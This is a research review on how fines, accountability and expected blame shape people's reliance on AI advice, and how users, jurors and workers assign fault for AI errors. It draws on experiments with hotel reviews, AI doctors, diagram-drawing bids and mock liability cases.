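The penalty may not have led more people to decline because those with AI expected to be right. If *p* is a person's chance of being right, an answer earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is positive only if *p* is above one half. Anyone who thinks they are more likely right than wrong should therefore answer. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with money at stake rated theirs at 73.5 out of 100 if they could ask the AI and at 37.7 if they could not. Taken at face value, the first group's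 confidence made answering look profitable. A penalty makes errors more expensive, but it does not help people recognize when they are about to make one. Participants did not follow this rule strictly, however, since people without AI still answered about four in five questions at an average confidence well below 50.

Penalties had a less welcome effect in another experiment. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) analysed data from 85 online workers who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on about half, and they gave no feedback. Forty participants expected fixed pay, and the other 45 expected to lose part of a bonus for every error. Each error cost 80 cents of a possible $2 in a high-stakes block, so a participant who made three errors would lose the whole bonus.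 In a low-stakes block, each error cost 10 cents of a possible $1.

In the high-stakes block, people facing penalties were significantly more likely than those on fixed pay to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, but they were no better at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes block, they were significantly worse at this than people on fixed pay. Haduong and Smith suggest that they were less cautious in that block because they would get some of the bonus even if they made many mistakes. Overall, people facing penalties changed 16.3% of their answers after seeing the AI's prediction, compared with 11.6% for people on fixed pay, and accuracy was almost the same (49% and 48%).

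So stakes reduced the use of AI advice in the film experiments and, if anything, increased it for the hotel reviews. The quality of the advice may explain part of the difference. Almost none of the AI's advice on the film questions was good, whereas half of the predictions about reviews were correct. It was also easier for people to have some idea of their own about a film they had seen than to tell an honest review from an invented one. People who care more about being right may rely on an AI more if they think its answers are better than their own.

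### How a penalty differs from accountability

A fine depends only on the outcome. Participants in the film study lost ten cents for a wrong answer whether they had thought hard or guessed, and nobody asked for their reasons. Accountable people have to satisfy someone else, so a good explanation may protect them after a bad result. Haduong and Smith describe a study of managers by Gazit and colleagues in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and led to less appropriate reliance on AI. The managers only reported what they would do, but the result is a reason not to assume that responsibility affects people the same way a fine does.

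A monetary penalty also leaves no way to shift blame, because a participant who repeats the AI's wrong answer loses the full ten cents. The film experiments therefore show how people use AI when they bear the whole cost of an error, but not what they do when blaming the AI could reduce their own penalty. Because rewards and penalties always came together, the experiments also cannot show which of the two mattered.

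Accountable people may also choose whatever their audience wants to hear. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people often work harder and decide better when they are more accountable, but that anticipating someone else's preferences sometimes makes their decisions worse. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), which found that accountability generally helped most when people knew about it before deciding and did not know their audience. Employees usually do know their audience. If a hospital's managers have just spent heavily on a diagnostic system, agreeing with it may be the easiest choice for a doctor to defend, so accountability could increase over-reliance.

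### When someone else could take the blame

Researchers have also studied whether machines give people moral cover, a way to benefit from wrongdoing while feeling or appearing less responsible for it. In a study by Köbis and colleagues (2025), people instructed machines to report die rolls and earned more money for higher reports. They asked for more cheating when they could give the machine a broad goal, such as making more profit, than when they had to spell out a dishonest rule.

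Die-roll experiments can test advice as well as delegation. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), participants read advice before reporting a roll, and their pay depended on the number they reported, not the one they saw. Since they had seen the roll themselves, the advice could give them no information about it, only encouragement or an excuse.

For the same reason, neither design measures automation bias. A person who gets a machine to cheat knows the truth and gets what they wanted. These experiments show how willing people are to delegate an unpleasant act to a machine, which is relevant to blame, but not whether the same people would overlook a machine's genuine error.

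Moral cover protects people from punishment only if others accept the excuse. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) provides a way to measure this with real money at stake. Evaluators learn what a decision-maker chose and whether an AI, a human or nobody had advised it. They can then spend up to 20 of their own 70 points on punishment, and each point they spend takes three from the decision-maker. Comparing punishment after AI advice with punishment after no advice shows how much the AI advice protects decision-makers. This figure would be useful for the expected-blame account, which has so far relied on an assumption about how much less blame people face when they follow an aid.

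A further step would be to change who answers for an AI's errors and then measure reliance. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, registered a trial that does this, due to run until December 2027. Participants forecast demand for products, see an AI's forecast and can revise their own. Some learn that they are responsible for the AI's errors, and others that a separate analytics team is. The main measure is the weight that people put on the advice:

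weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (AI's forecast − first forecast).

Someone who first predicts sales of 100 units, sees that the AI predicts 140 and settles on 130 gives the AI's forecast a weight of 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of zero would mean ignoring the forecast, and a weight of one would mean adopting it completely. If people rely more on an AI when someone else takes the blame, the weight should be higher for those who know that the analytics team is responsible.

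However, a higher weight would not be conclusive. The analytics team also monitors and corrects the AI, so participants may rely more on its forecasts because they expect better ones. Dharanikota and Ilango plan a second experiment that separates three parts of accountability: who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. Each experiment should have about 400 participants in five groups. If changing only who bears the blame altered the weight participants put on advice, that would be much clearer evidence that people rely on AI differently when they expect someone else to answer for its mistakes.

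## How the explanation of an AI error affects later use

When an AI makes a mistake, the user has to decide whether to rely on it again. The cause they attribute the error to could change how much they trust the AI or how many more errors they expect, and so affect what they do with its next piece of advice. In Weiner's theory, expectations depend on whether the cause seems likely to last. Most experiments on this subject measure what people think of an AI after an error or what they say they would do next, but not what they actually do.

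### Errors that people expect to see again

The way a company describes a system can change how lasting its errors seem, according to *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023). In the first of three experiments, 286 people predicted the first-year grades of 12 real students, one per round, with the help of a forecast. Half read that the forecast came from an "algorithmic" system, which follows fixed rules, and half that it came from an "AI" system, which learns. Both groups saw the same forecasts, which were almost perfect except in round six, when the forecast was off by more than 20%. After each round, participants rated their confidence in the system from 0% to 100%.

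After the error, average trust was 67 for the AI system and 57 for the algorithmic one. Trust then recovered by about 2.4 points a round for the AI system and 1.6 for the algorithmic one. Some of the ten-point gap may have existed before the error, since this comparison did not adjust for earlier trust. The other two experiments did adjust for it, and trust in the AI system was still higher after the error. Their unadjusted gaps were smaller, about 4.5 points.

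Candrian and Scherer also asked participants in the first experiment how likely a similar error was to happen again. People whose system was described as algorithmic rated this 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale, and people who expected another error were less satisfied with the system. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much control they thought the system had over the cause. This fits Weiner's theory, but the effect was small. Satisfaction was 0.11 points lower for each extra point of expected recurrence, so the description lowered satisfaction through expected recurrence by about 0.12 points out of seven. The analysis also covers satisfaction, not trust. Participants answered both questions at the end, so some may have predicted more errors because they disliked the system.

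A hard task could also excuse an error. In the second experiment, 657 people forecast the prices of either stocks or cryptocurrencies, after reading that cryptocurrencies were much less stable. After the error, people forecasting stocks trusted the AI system seven points more than the algorithmic one. Among people forecasting cryptocurrencies, the difference was only two points and was not significant. Candrian and Scherer conclude that difficulty removes the difference between the systems. The evidence for this is weak, because the test of whether the trust gap differed between the two tasks was not significant either. They also did not ask these participants what had caused the error.

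In the third experiment, with 561 people, half saw a short explanation of why the error had happened. The explanation made no immediate difference to trust, but over the following rounds, trust in the algorithmic system rose by about 1.7 points a round with an explanation and 0.9 without one, a gap of about four points by the last round. Trust in the AI system rose by about 1.3 points a round with or without an explanation. Perhaps the explanation convinced people that a rule-based system would not repeat its mistake, while people with the AI system already expected it to learn. This is a guess, because the experiment did not measure beliefs about the cause.

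Participants may have responded to the descriptions more than to the names, as Candrian and Scherer acknowledge. This matters little for the question of attribution, because the descriptions gave people a reason to think that one system would correct itself and the other would not. It matters more that this reason was false. Both groups saw the same forecasts, so the "AI" had learned nothing that the "algorithm" had not, and the additional trust was unwarranted. It is unknown whether that trust led anyone to follow the forecasts more closely. In the two price experiments, participants could revise their own forecast after seeing the system's, which would allow researchers to calculate the weight on advice, but the published results cover only trust and satisfaction.

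People may also judge an AI's failure by how much they expected of it. In *How do people react to AI failure?* (Jones-Jang and Park, 2023), 541 adults in the United States read about either a patient who died after brain surgery or a plaintiff who lost a lawsuit. They rated the decision's fairness at 2.72 out of 5 when people had made it and 2.28 when an AI had. Participants thought the AI performed less consistently, which lowered its rating by 0.10 points. They also thought it had less control over the outcome, which excused it slightly and raised its rating by 0.03. Together, these two beliefs account for only about a sixth of the gap.

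In a second experiment with 599 people, participants judged an AI more harshly than a person when experts had given the participants a 97% chance of winning their case or getting a job, but not when the chance was 50%. Jones-Jang and Park take this as evidence that people expect machines to be perfect. But the percentage described the participant's chances rather than the AI's record, so a strong candidate whom an AI rejects may just conclude that it misjudged them. A person can also call a decision unfair without intending to avoid the system that made it.

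### Users who hold themselves responsible

Customers often have to decide whether to go back to a service that has let them down. Meyer, Schwede and colleagues (2023), in *Users taking the blame?*, asked whether that depends on how responsible customers feel for what happened. In their first experiment, 325 people imagined feeling ill and describing their symptoms to a humanoid robot at a doctor's office. Depending on the version, the robot gave a diagnosis, said that it could not give one, or said so and handed them over to a human doctor, who did. In the second, 249 people imagined a similar robot recommending a treatment at a dermatologist's. These are the second experiment's average ratings of responsibility, from 1 to 7:

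| Outcome | User | Robot | Dermatologist's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 3.65 | 4.63 | 4.61 |
| Failure | 2.07 | 5.03 | 5.66 |
| Failure, then a human takes over | 2.79 | 4.36 | 5.04 |

Participants took less responsibility for failure than for success, as self-serving bias predicts. They shifted the blame mainly to the practice, whose responsibility rating was one point higher for failure than for success. The robot's rating was 0.4 higher, which was not significant. Participants did hold the robot responsible for failure, rating it above the middle of the scale, but they held it almost as responsible for success. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people see a robot as a representative of the firm that uses it.

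People who took more responsibility themselves were more willing to use the robot again. Each extra point of responsibility they took went with 0.19 points more willingness in the first experiment and 0.59 points more in the second. The published test statistics imply correlations of about 0.19 and 0.46, so the relation was weak in the first experiment and fairly strong in the second. It held after accounting for whether the robot had succeeded, so it did not arise only because success made people both take more responsibility and want to use the robot again.

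Meyer and colleagues explain the relation by control, arguing that people like to feel they influenced a result and so like the technology that let them. Weiner's theory also suggests that the cause of the failure may seem temporary, since a patient who thinks they described their symptoms badly can describe them better next time. The researchers left stability out because earlier service research had found it less relevant after failures, so they could not compare the two explanations. Candrian and Scherer's results suggest that stability would have been worth including. Meyer and colleagues also did not assign participants to feel responsible, so people who like robots may both feel more involved and want to return, without either feeling causing the other.

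The experiments measured whether participants intended to use the robot again, which could differ greatly from what they would actually do. Participants looked at a picture and imagined the visit, so they had nothing to lose by saying they would return. A patient with a real rash might ask for a human doctor. The robot's failure was also harmless because it admitted that it had no answer. Returning to such a robot is not necessarily over-reliance, and the experiments cannot show whether people who blame themselves would be slower to notice a wrong diagnosis.

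### When the AI explains its own mistake

Chatbots can explain their own errors. In an experiment reported in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025), 512 people in China imagined asking an AI doctor how much fish oil to take and getting advice that conflicted with what they already knew. The AI doctor then either accepted the blame, saying it had retrieved inaccurate information, or pointed to an outside cause, saying the user had not told it enough. It also offered either detailed information or sympathy, and appeared as either a human-like doctor or an ordinary chat window.

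Average trust fell from 5.35 out of 7 before the conversation to 3.19 after the bad advice, then rose to 3.88 after the AI doctor's account, regaining about a third of the loss. It is uncertain how much of that recovery the account caused, because every participant saw one. The table shows final trust for each version of the account.

| AI doctor | AI doctor blamed itself | AI doctor blamed the user |
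|---|---|---|
| Chat window, with information | 4.11 | 3.36 |
| Chat window, with sympathy | 3.82 | 3.61 |
| Human-like, with information | 3.89 | 3.73 |
| Human-like, with sympathy | 4.13 | 4.38 |

Accepting blame restored slightly more trust on average (3.99 against 3.77), a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of that advantage comes from the first row. With about 64 people in each group, the margin of error on each row's difference is roughly 0.4 points, and only the first row's difference exceeds it. The averages across the two human-like rows are nearly equal (4.06 and 4.01), which gives little support to Chen and colleagues' conclusion that a human-like AI doctor does better by pointing to an outside cause. A safer conclusion is that blaming the user restores less trust when the excuse comes from a plain chat window and is followed by facts. The same excuse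 from a human-like doctor, with some sympathy, produced the highest trust.

Accepting blame may help in one case and not in another because it gives users reasons both to trust the system less and to expect fewer errors. It places the fault in the system, but it also suggests that someone has found the fault and might correct it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, among people, accepting blame for a lapse in competence works better than an excuse because it signals honesty and a greater chance of improvement. Other studies they cite found that accepting blame can attract more blame, and that a human-like AI regained more trust when it apologized and attributed the error to an outside cause.

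Much should depend on what the AI admits to. "I retrieved an inaccurate figure" describes a slip that may not happen again. "I can't judge doses reliably" accepts just as much blame but describes a lasting weakness, so a sensible user would stop asking about doses. Repetition should matter too, since a third apology for the same slip is evidence that nobody has fixed it. The experiment tested neither possibility, because it covered only one failure and one fairly excusable admission. Its result fits Candrian and Scherer's finding that an explanation helped only the system that people did not expect to learn, if people also see a plain chat window as more of a fixed tool than a human-like doctor is. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that people expect a tool to answer for its errors but forgive a human-like agent more readily.

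However, people do not always forgive human-like machines more readily. Huang and Lo found that customers were less forgiving of more human-like service robots, but only when the failure was in how the robot delivered the service rather than in the outcome.

The AI doctor's excuse gave users a reason to expect better results, because someone who gave too little information can give more next time. That was not enough for the excuse to work well, and many users do not seem to have believed it. When asked whether the AI's inaccurate information had caused the failure, people who had read that they were to blame gave an average answer of 3.5 out of 7, close to undecided. Meyer and colleagues found that people who held themselves responsible were more willing to return, but their participants reached that view by themselves, whereas the AI doctor told users that they were at fault. An excuse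 that users reject gives them another reason to doubt the AI, in addition to the original error.

Participants who ended with more trust also said they were more willing to consult an AI doctor again, by about 0.9 points for each additional point of trust. They answered the questions about trust and willingness in the same session, based on a conversation they had only read. Chen and colleagues did not report whether accepting blame rather than making an excuse changed that willingness.

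### Paying to use an AI after seeing it fail

Asking people to spend money on an AI comes closer to measuring actual use. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, first showed 577 adults in the United States ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram from another person's written instructions. The AI failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, and earned 50 cents whenever it succeeded. If a bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, the participant paid that price and used the AI, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what the chance seemed worth.

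Bids averaged 27 cents after participants saw the AI make one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Because the researchers assigned the number of errors at random, this is good evidence that seeing an AI fail makes people use it less. If participants had treated the AI's success rate as their own chance of earning 50 cents, that chance would have been worth 45 cents after one error (90%), 35 after three (70%) and 25 after five (50%). Bids fell less steeply than this, and by this standard the people who saw the fewest errors undervalued the AI most. But a low bid may have reflected a reluctance to gamble or, because participants had to write the instructions themselves, doubt about their own skill.

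The experiment did not ask people what had caused the AI's errors, but it varied whether the AI failed on complex or simple diagrams. This should affect how people explain the errors, because complexity is an obvious excuse for failure. People bid 25 cents on average if the AI had failed on complex diagrams and 23 cents if it had failed on simple ones, a difference that was not significant. Failures on simple diagrams lowered people's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them by 0.09 points more than failures on complex ones. Because expectations changed without a clear change in bids, a study that measured only expectations would have overstated the effect on use.

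Anthis and colleagues had expected simple failures to deter people more than complex ones, because simple failures make an AI harder to predict. They suggest that participants may have found both patterns equally easy to learn. Even if it is strange for an AI to fail on simple diagrams, its user can avoid giving it any. In a follow-up analysis, however, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five simple failures than after five complex ones. This was one of dozens of comparisons, but the difference was still significant after correcting for that.

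The main result rules out a large effect of difficulty on bids, but not a modest one. The estimated difference between simple and complex failures was about one cent, with a standard error of one cent, so a true difference of three cents is plausible. That would be as large as the effect of seeing two more errors.

### One obvious mistake by a person or a machine

Another way to test the chain is to keep the error the same and change who makes it. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022) did this in three online experiments, reported in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, using data collected from November 2020 to April 2021. Participants made ten decisions, each with a recommendation from an AI, a conventional decision support system or an experienced human colleague. They assessed loan applications in one experiment, simulated X-rays in another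 and containers at a chemical plant in the third. For half of the participants, the seventh recommendation was plainly wrong, such as a full loan for an applicant with no job and heavy debts. The final samples were 281, 268 and 274 people.

Participants held the human colleague much more responsible than the machines. When asked in the loan experiment whether their adviser took responsibility for its actions, they gave the human 5.1 out of 7, the AI 3.7 and the decision support system 3.4. They also trusted the human more, at 85 out of 100 compared with 76 for the AI and 78 for the decision support system. But they departed from all three advisers' recommendations about equally, and thought the three were about equally reliable. Behaviour in this experiment therefore matched perceived reliability, but did not visibly reflect the large difference in responsibility.

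The question about responsibility is a poor measure of blame, though. Saying that someone takes responsibility for their actions is usually a compliment, and in the chemical-plant experiment a failure lowered all the main ratings of the adviser. An adviser that people blamed more could therefore have scored lower on this question. Rieger and colleagues did not test whether participants who gave higher responsibility ratings relied on the adviser more or less.

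The wrong recommendation seemed to reduce reliance in every experiment. In the loan experiment, people who had received it departed from the recommended amounts by 3,905 on average, compared with 2,601 for people who saw only correct recommendations. But the measure Rieger and colleagues describe covers all ten trials, including the seventh, where people were right to depart from the advice. If the figures are averages over ten trials, an extra departure of about 13,000 on the seventh loan would account for the whole difference, even if nobody changed how they treated the last three recommendations.

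The researchers added to the problem by excluding everyone who had followed the wrong recommendation exactly, because they could not tell over-trust from inattention. This removed 19, 32 and 26 people, or about 13%, 21% and 17% of those who received it. These people were the most likely to have committed an error of commission, and perhaps the least likely to change after it. Only the groups that saw a failure lost such people, so the remaining participants in those groups would look more independent than the others even if the error had no effect. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence about ratings than about later reliance.

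### Whether blame predicted later use

The table lists what each set of experiments measured, which is often less than the whole chain.

| Experiments | Cause or responsibility | Trust or a similar rating | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candrian and Scherer | Measured in one of three | Trust and satisfaction | Not reported |
| Jones-Jang and Park | Perceived control | Fairness | No |
| Meyer and colleagues | Measured | No | Intention |
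| Chen and colleagues | Varied by the AI's account | Trust | Intention |
| Anthis and colleagues | Not measured | Expected usefulness | Bids for real money |
| Rieger and colleagues | Measured after all ten decisions | Trust and reliability | Mixed with the response to the error |

None of these studies tested whether people who blamed an AI more for an error relied on it less afterwards. The best-supported influence on later use is the number of errors people saw, because Anthis and colleagues varied it at random and recorded choices that cost money. Seeing five errors instead of one could also have made people blame the AI more, which may explain part of the effect, but nobody measured that. If blame had a major separate effect, though, failures on simple diagrams would probably have lowered bids clearly more than failures on complex ones.

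Whether users expect an error to recur seems more likely than blame to explain their later use of the AI. Candrian and Scherer changed this expectation with a description alone, while the record of errors stayed the same, and trust changed in the direction that Weiner's theory predicts. It remains to be shown that this change in trust affects the user's next decision. *Adjust for Trust* hypothesizes that high trust after one problem leads users to accept more wrong recommendations on the next, and that low trust leads them to reject more right ones. Testing this seems to require measuring trust after every problem, because earlier studies found that a person's general tendency to trust did not predict reliance.

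The naval strategy game that Parakh and Feigh designed collects nearly all the data needed to trace how a player's explanation of an AI error affects later reliance. After each of six games, players indicated where they thought each AI adviser had gone wrong and rated how much they would trust it. Most then played another game with the same advisers. Researchers could compare a player who wrongly blamed the defence adviser for a loss with one who blamed the attack adviser after a similar game. If the player who blamed the defence adviser then ignored good advice about defence and the other did not, the explanation of the error would have affected reliance separately from the error itself.

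## Expected credit and blame at work: jurors, workers and accidents

People may also change how they use an AI before it makes any mistake, because they expect a patient, customer or employer to blame them if it does. The expected-blame account predicts this change, but its direction depends on which errors would bring the most blame. Most of the available evidence comes from people who assign blame, such as mock jurors, managers and accident investigators, and much less comes from professionals deciding whether to follow an AI.

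### Following or overriding advice

Suppose a radiologist thinks a scan is clear, but an AI flags a possible tumour. The radiologist can follow the AI and order more tests, or override it and send the patient home.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist follows the AI | Credit for finding the tumour, perhaps shared with the AI | Blame for needless tests |
| Radiologist overrides the AI | Blame for ignoring a correct warning | Credit for spotting a false alarm, if anyone notices |

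Let *p* be the radiologist's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. Weighting each outcome by its probability, a radiologist who cares only about credit and blame should follow the AI when

*p* × (credit for following rightly + blame for overriding wrongly) > (1 − *p*) × (credit for overriding rightly + blame for following wrongly).

These invented values show how the balance can shift:

| Credit for following rightly | Credit for overriding rightly | Blame for following wrongly | Blame for overriding wrongly | Follow if the AI's chance of being right is above |
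|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 60% |

In the first row, the radiologist follows whichever judgement is more likely to be right, the AI's or their own. In the second, they would follow an AI they thought had only a 40% chance of being right, and in the third they would override one they thought had a 60% chance. Doubling every value in a row leaves its percentage unchanged, so heavier liability for all errors gives the radiologist no reason to favour either the AI or their own judgement. It may, however, give them a reason to look at the scan again.

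Missing a tumour is usually worse than ordering a needless test, and probably brings more blame. Radiologists who fear blame would then have reason to follow the AI when it flags a scan they think is clear, and to override it when it calls a scan clear but they see a possible tumour. Researchers who counted only how often radiologists followed the AI might find no effect of liability, because the two changes could cancel out.

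A radiologist's risk of blame also depends on working conditions. Overriding the AI is riskier if the hospital stores its warnings, since a lawyer could later use one as proof that the radiologist had been warned about the tumour. Following the AI's advice is riskier if the hospital never approved the AI, or if the advice departs from what most doctors would do.

### How mock jurors reassign an AI's fault

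A professional who hopes an AI will take some of the blame has to consider what happens in court, where an AI cannot be a defendant. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested this with 199 people in the United States, recruited online in 2026, who each judged two of four accidents. In one, an editor used an AI system on an author's unpublished manuscript and the system leaked the contents. In another, an AI deleted a business's files. In the third, someone passed a weight-loss plan to a friend with kidney problems, and in the fourth, someone used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping.

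Participants first divided 100% of the legal fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so in nearly 40% of judgements about the manuscript and the deleted files, where the deployer had contributed to the harm, but in only 16% of those about the kidnapping and 10% of those about the weight-loss plan. Participants who thought everyday AI systems had more of a mind were hardly more likely to blame the AI. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted files, reasoning that it had acted without checking with anyone. Another gave it 35%, but noted that it could delete files only because the deployer's settings allowed it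 to.

Three participants happened to divide the fault for the leaked manuscript identically in the first round, then reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second round, participant 1 | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second round, participant 2 | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second round, participant 3 | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

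The first participant moved all of the AI's fault to the deployer. The second kept the other parties' shares in roughly the same proportions. The third increased the shares of the author and the editor and reduced the deployer's.

In 71 of the 97 judgements that had given the AI some fault (73%), participants moved at least part of that fault to the victim or the user. This count includes people who, like the second participant, only scaled up the remaining shares. Participants raised the victim's or user's share by more than scaling would in only 26 of 95 judgements (27%). The 73% figure matters more for who pays, but the 27% figure is better evidence that some people prefer to blame someone other than the deployer. Some of those 26 judgements may still reflect second thoughts, because nobody divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

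If the author lost $100,000 and each party paid for its own share of the fault, the editor would owe $35,000 under the first participant's division and $45,000 under the third's. The author would recover $90,000 or $75,000, respectively. An editor who expected to blame the AI might therefore be held responsible for part of the AI's fault.

The rules for turning fault into payment can matter even more. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect everything they are owed from any defendant who is partly at fault. With the third participant's division, the editor could owe $75,000 if the deployer could not pay. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing. In a third round, some participants learned about a rule with this kind of cutoff for the victim's fault and saw how their percentages translated into money.

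Few participants changed their findings to get around the threshold. They moved a share of fault across it in 10 of 258 judgements (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among participants who had learned only about rules without a threshold. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to be paid, and gave the same reasons as before. With all the threshold rules combined, participants were 3.9 percentage points more likely to end on the side that favoured the victim. On this evidence, a professional's expected payment depends more on the legal rule than on jurors adjusting their findings to soften it.

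Those rules are changing. According to the same article, the European Union holds producers strictly liable for AI products released from 9 December 2026, so victims need not prove negligence. Such a rule could make users expect the producer to pay for more of an AI's errors, but a doctor couldn't learn from the rule alone whether following or overriding the AI was safer.

The experiment doesn't answer that either, because it did not compare professionals who followed an AI's advice with those who overrode it. Participants did, however, answer questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. Among parties who had caused harm unintentionally, those with more of these grounds for blame received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the researchers randomly shuffled the shares of fault. A radiologist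 who overrides a correct warning clearly could have prevented the harm, while one who follows wrong advice may seem less able to have prevented it, at least if the error was hard to spot. If jurors reasoned this way, overriding would be the riskier choice in many cases.

However, these participants worked alone and only divided fault, whereas real jurors deliberate and return verdicts. Professionals may also misjudge what jurors would do. To learn whether liability changes reliance, researchers would need to tell doctors who would be liable for which errors, then record how often they followed right and wrong advice. The registered demand-forecasting trial described earlier has a similar design, but it assigns responsibility within a company, without patients or courts.

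### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over the system. Less of the blame then falls on the system and the companies behind it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

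SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents at work. Management guidance often recommends naming a person accountable for each agent. The essay warns that this person may be an employee who did not design the agent, cannot fully inspect it and had little power to stop it. It also describes interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend AI systems' decisions.

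Being in a crumple zone does not clearly make someone rely on an AI more or less. An employee who will be blamed whether they follow the agent or override it has good reason to check its work, but only if they have the time and information to do so. Otherwise, the only way to avoid blame may be to refuse the role.

The people who trust a system may also not be the ones who take the blame for it. Kahn and colleagues describe the UK Post Office scandal, in which errors in an accounting system that was not AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Those who accepted the system's figures found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong. Fear of blame could have protected the sub-postmasters only if the people who believed the software had felt it.

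Joseph Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, tested whether people blame operators too much when a machine suddenly hands over control. One set of experiments described a crash in a partly self-driving car, and the other described a racially biased bail decision made with an algorithm's help. Participants, all eligible for jury service, gave the human most of the fault, even when the human was so disadvantaged that they probably could not have met any reasonable standard of care. The result was similar whether Avery asked about fault, cause, blame or legal liability.

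When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally, so they were not simply blaming whoever had control last. They also assigned more fault to parties they thought more capable of moral choice. This correlation suggests, but cannot prove, that people focus on the operator because a machine seems an unsuitable target for blame. The pattern fits Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that an employee looks more responsible with an AI teammate than with a human one.

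Avery relies on decades of earlier research to show that the operators were blamed too much, since ratings alone cannot show this. That research found that people are bad at taking over from machines. They become complacent and inattentive, lose skills and trust the machine too much. In a final study, teaching people about these problems partly corrected the bias.

The same features were present in a real case in 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian. Video shows the driver looking down until moments before the impact, and a grand jury later indicted her for negligent homicide. Expecting such consequences gives an operator a strong reason to watch the road, but attention can drift unintentionally, which limits how much fear of blame can help. Similarly, an order to check the aid did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's simulated cockpit.

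### Unclear responsibility at work

Many organisations have not decided who will answer for an AI's mistakes. Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) compared leaders' views with those of entry- and mid-level employees for the first time. Managers find it unclear who should be responsible as companies give AI systems more autonomy, according to *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026), an article on the report's findings about blame.

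Wharton and GBK Collective surveyed 1,416 people at US companies. Their press release on the results, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026), reports that 67% use AI agents to complete tasks or run workflows, but only 17% let them act autonomously. In most cases, then, a person is probably close enough to the agent to take the blame.

That person may be less prepared than their managers believe. In the same survey, 78% of leaders thought employees received adequate AI training, but only 56% of entry- and mid-level employees agreed. A manager who overestimates the training may see an employee's failure to catch an error as carelessness. The survey did not test whether this happens, but this gap could plausibly create a moral crumple zone.

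Other surveys also found confusion about who is responsible. The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 775 leaders, and 37% said that ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear (Sugue, 2026, *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*). Asana, which sells work-management software, asked workers who is to blame when an AI agent fails. According to Startups Magazine, 20% chose the end user, 18% the IT team and 9% the agent's creator, while 39% thought nobody was responsible or did not know.

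Workers blame leaders and safety teams rather than employees when AI-written safety documents that nobody has reviewed cause an injury (Tilo, 2026, *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*). But in Avery's vignettes, the operator received most of the fault. The results may differ because leaders and safety teams had a clear duty to arrange a review, whereas Avery's operators were the last safeguard.

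These surveys recorded opinions, not how people used AI. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers that measured both responsibility and checking. Managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee. They also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 percentage points more to the AI.

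The diffusion-of-responsibility account predicts both changes. They also fit laboratory evidence, summarised in RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), that people show less automation bias when they are accountable for their performance. But calling an AI an employee may also make it seem more competent, and managers who expect fewer mistakes have less reason to look for them. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to keep the label but tell managers that they alone would answer for any errors they missed.

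Still, this is more informative than asking managers whom they would blame, because it includes a count of the errors they missed. It also suggests that a company can weaken human review without changing the AI or the review procedure. If a company describes its software as a colleague to encourage staff to use it, they may miss more errors.

### Losing credit by using AI

Users may also worry about getting less credit for good work. If colleagues think the AI did the difficult part, a correct answer improves the user's reputation less than it would if the user had worked alone. In the driving vignettes described earlier, an active AI warning system reduced the driver's credit for avoiding a crash more than it reduced the blame for having one. An employee who expected the same treatment would expect using AI to reduce their credit for a success more than their blame for a failure.

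In the last row of the table of invented values, the two kinds of error bring equal blame, but overriding the AI and being right earns 8 units of credit, while following it and being right earns only 2. The user should then override any AI whose chance of being right is below 60%. Someone trying to look skilful could therefore reject good advice without disliking AI or misjudging its accuracy.

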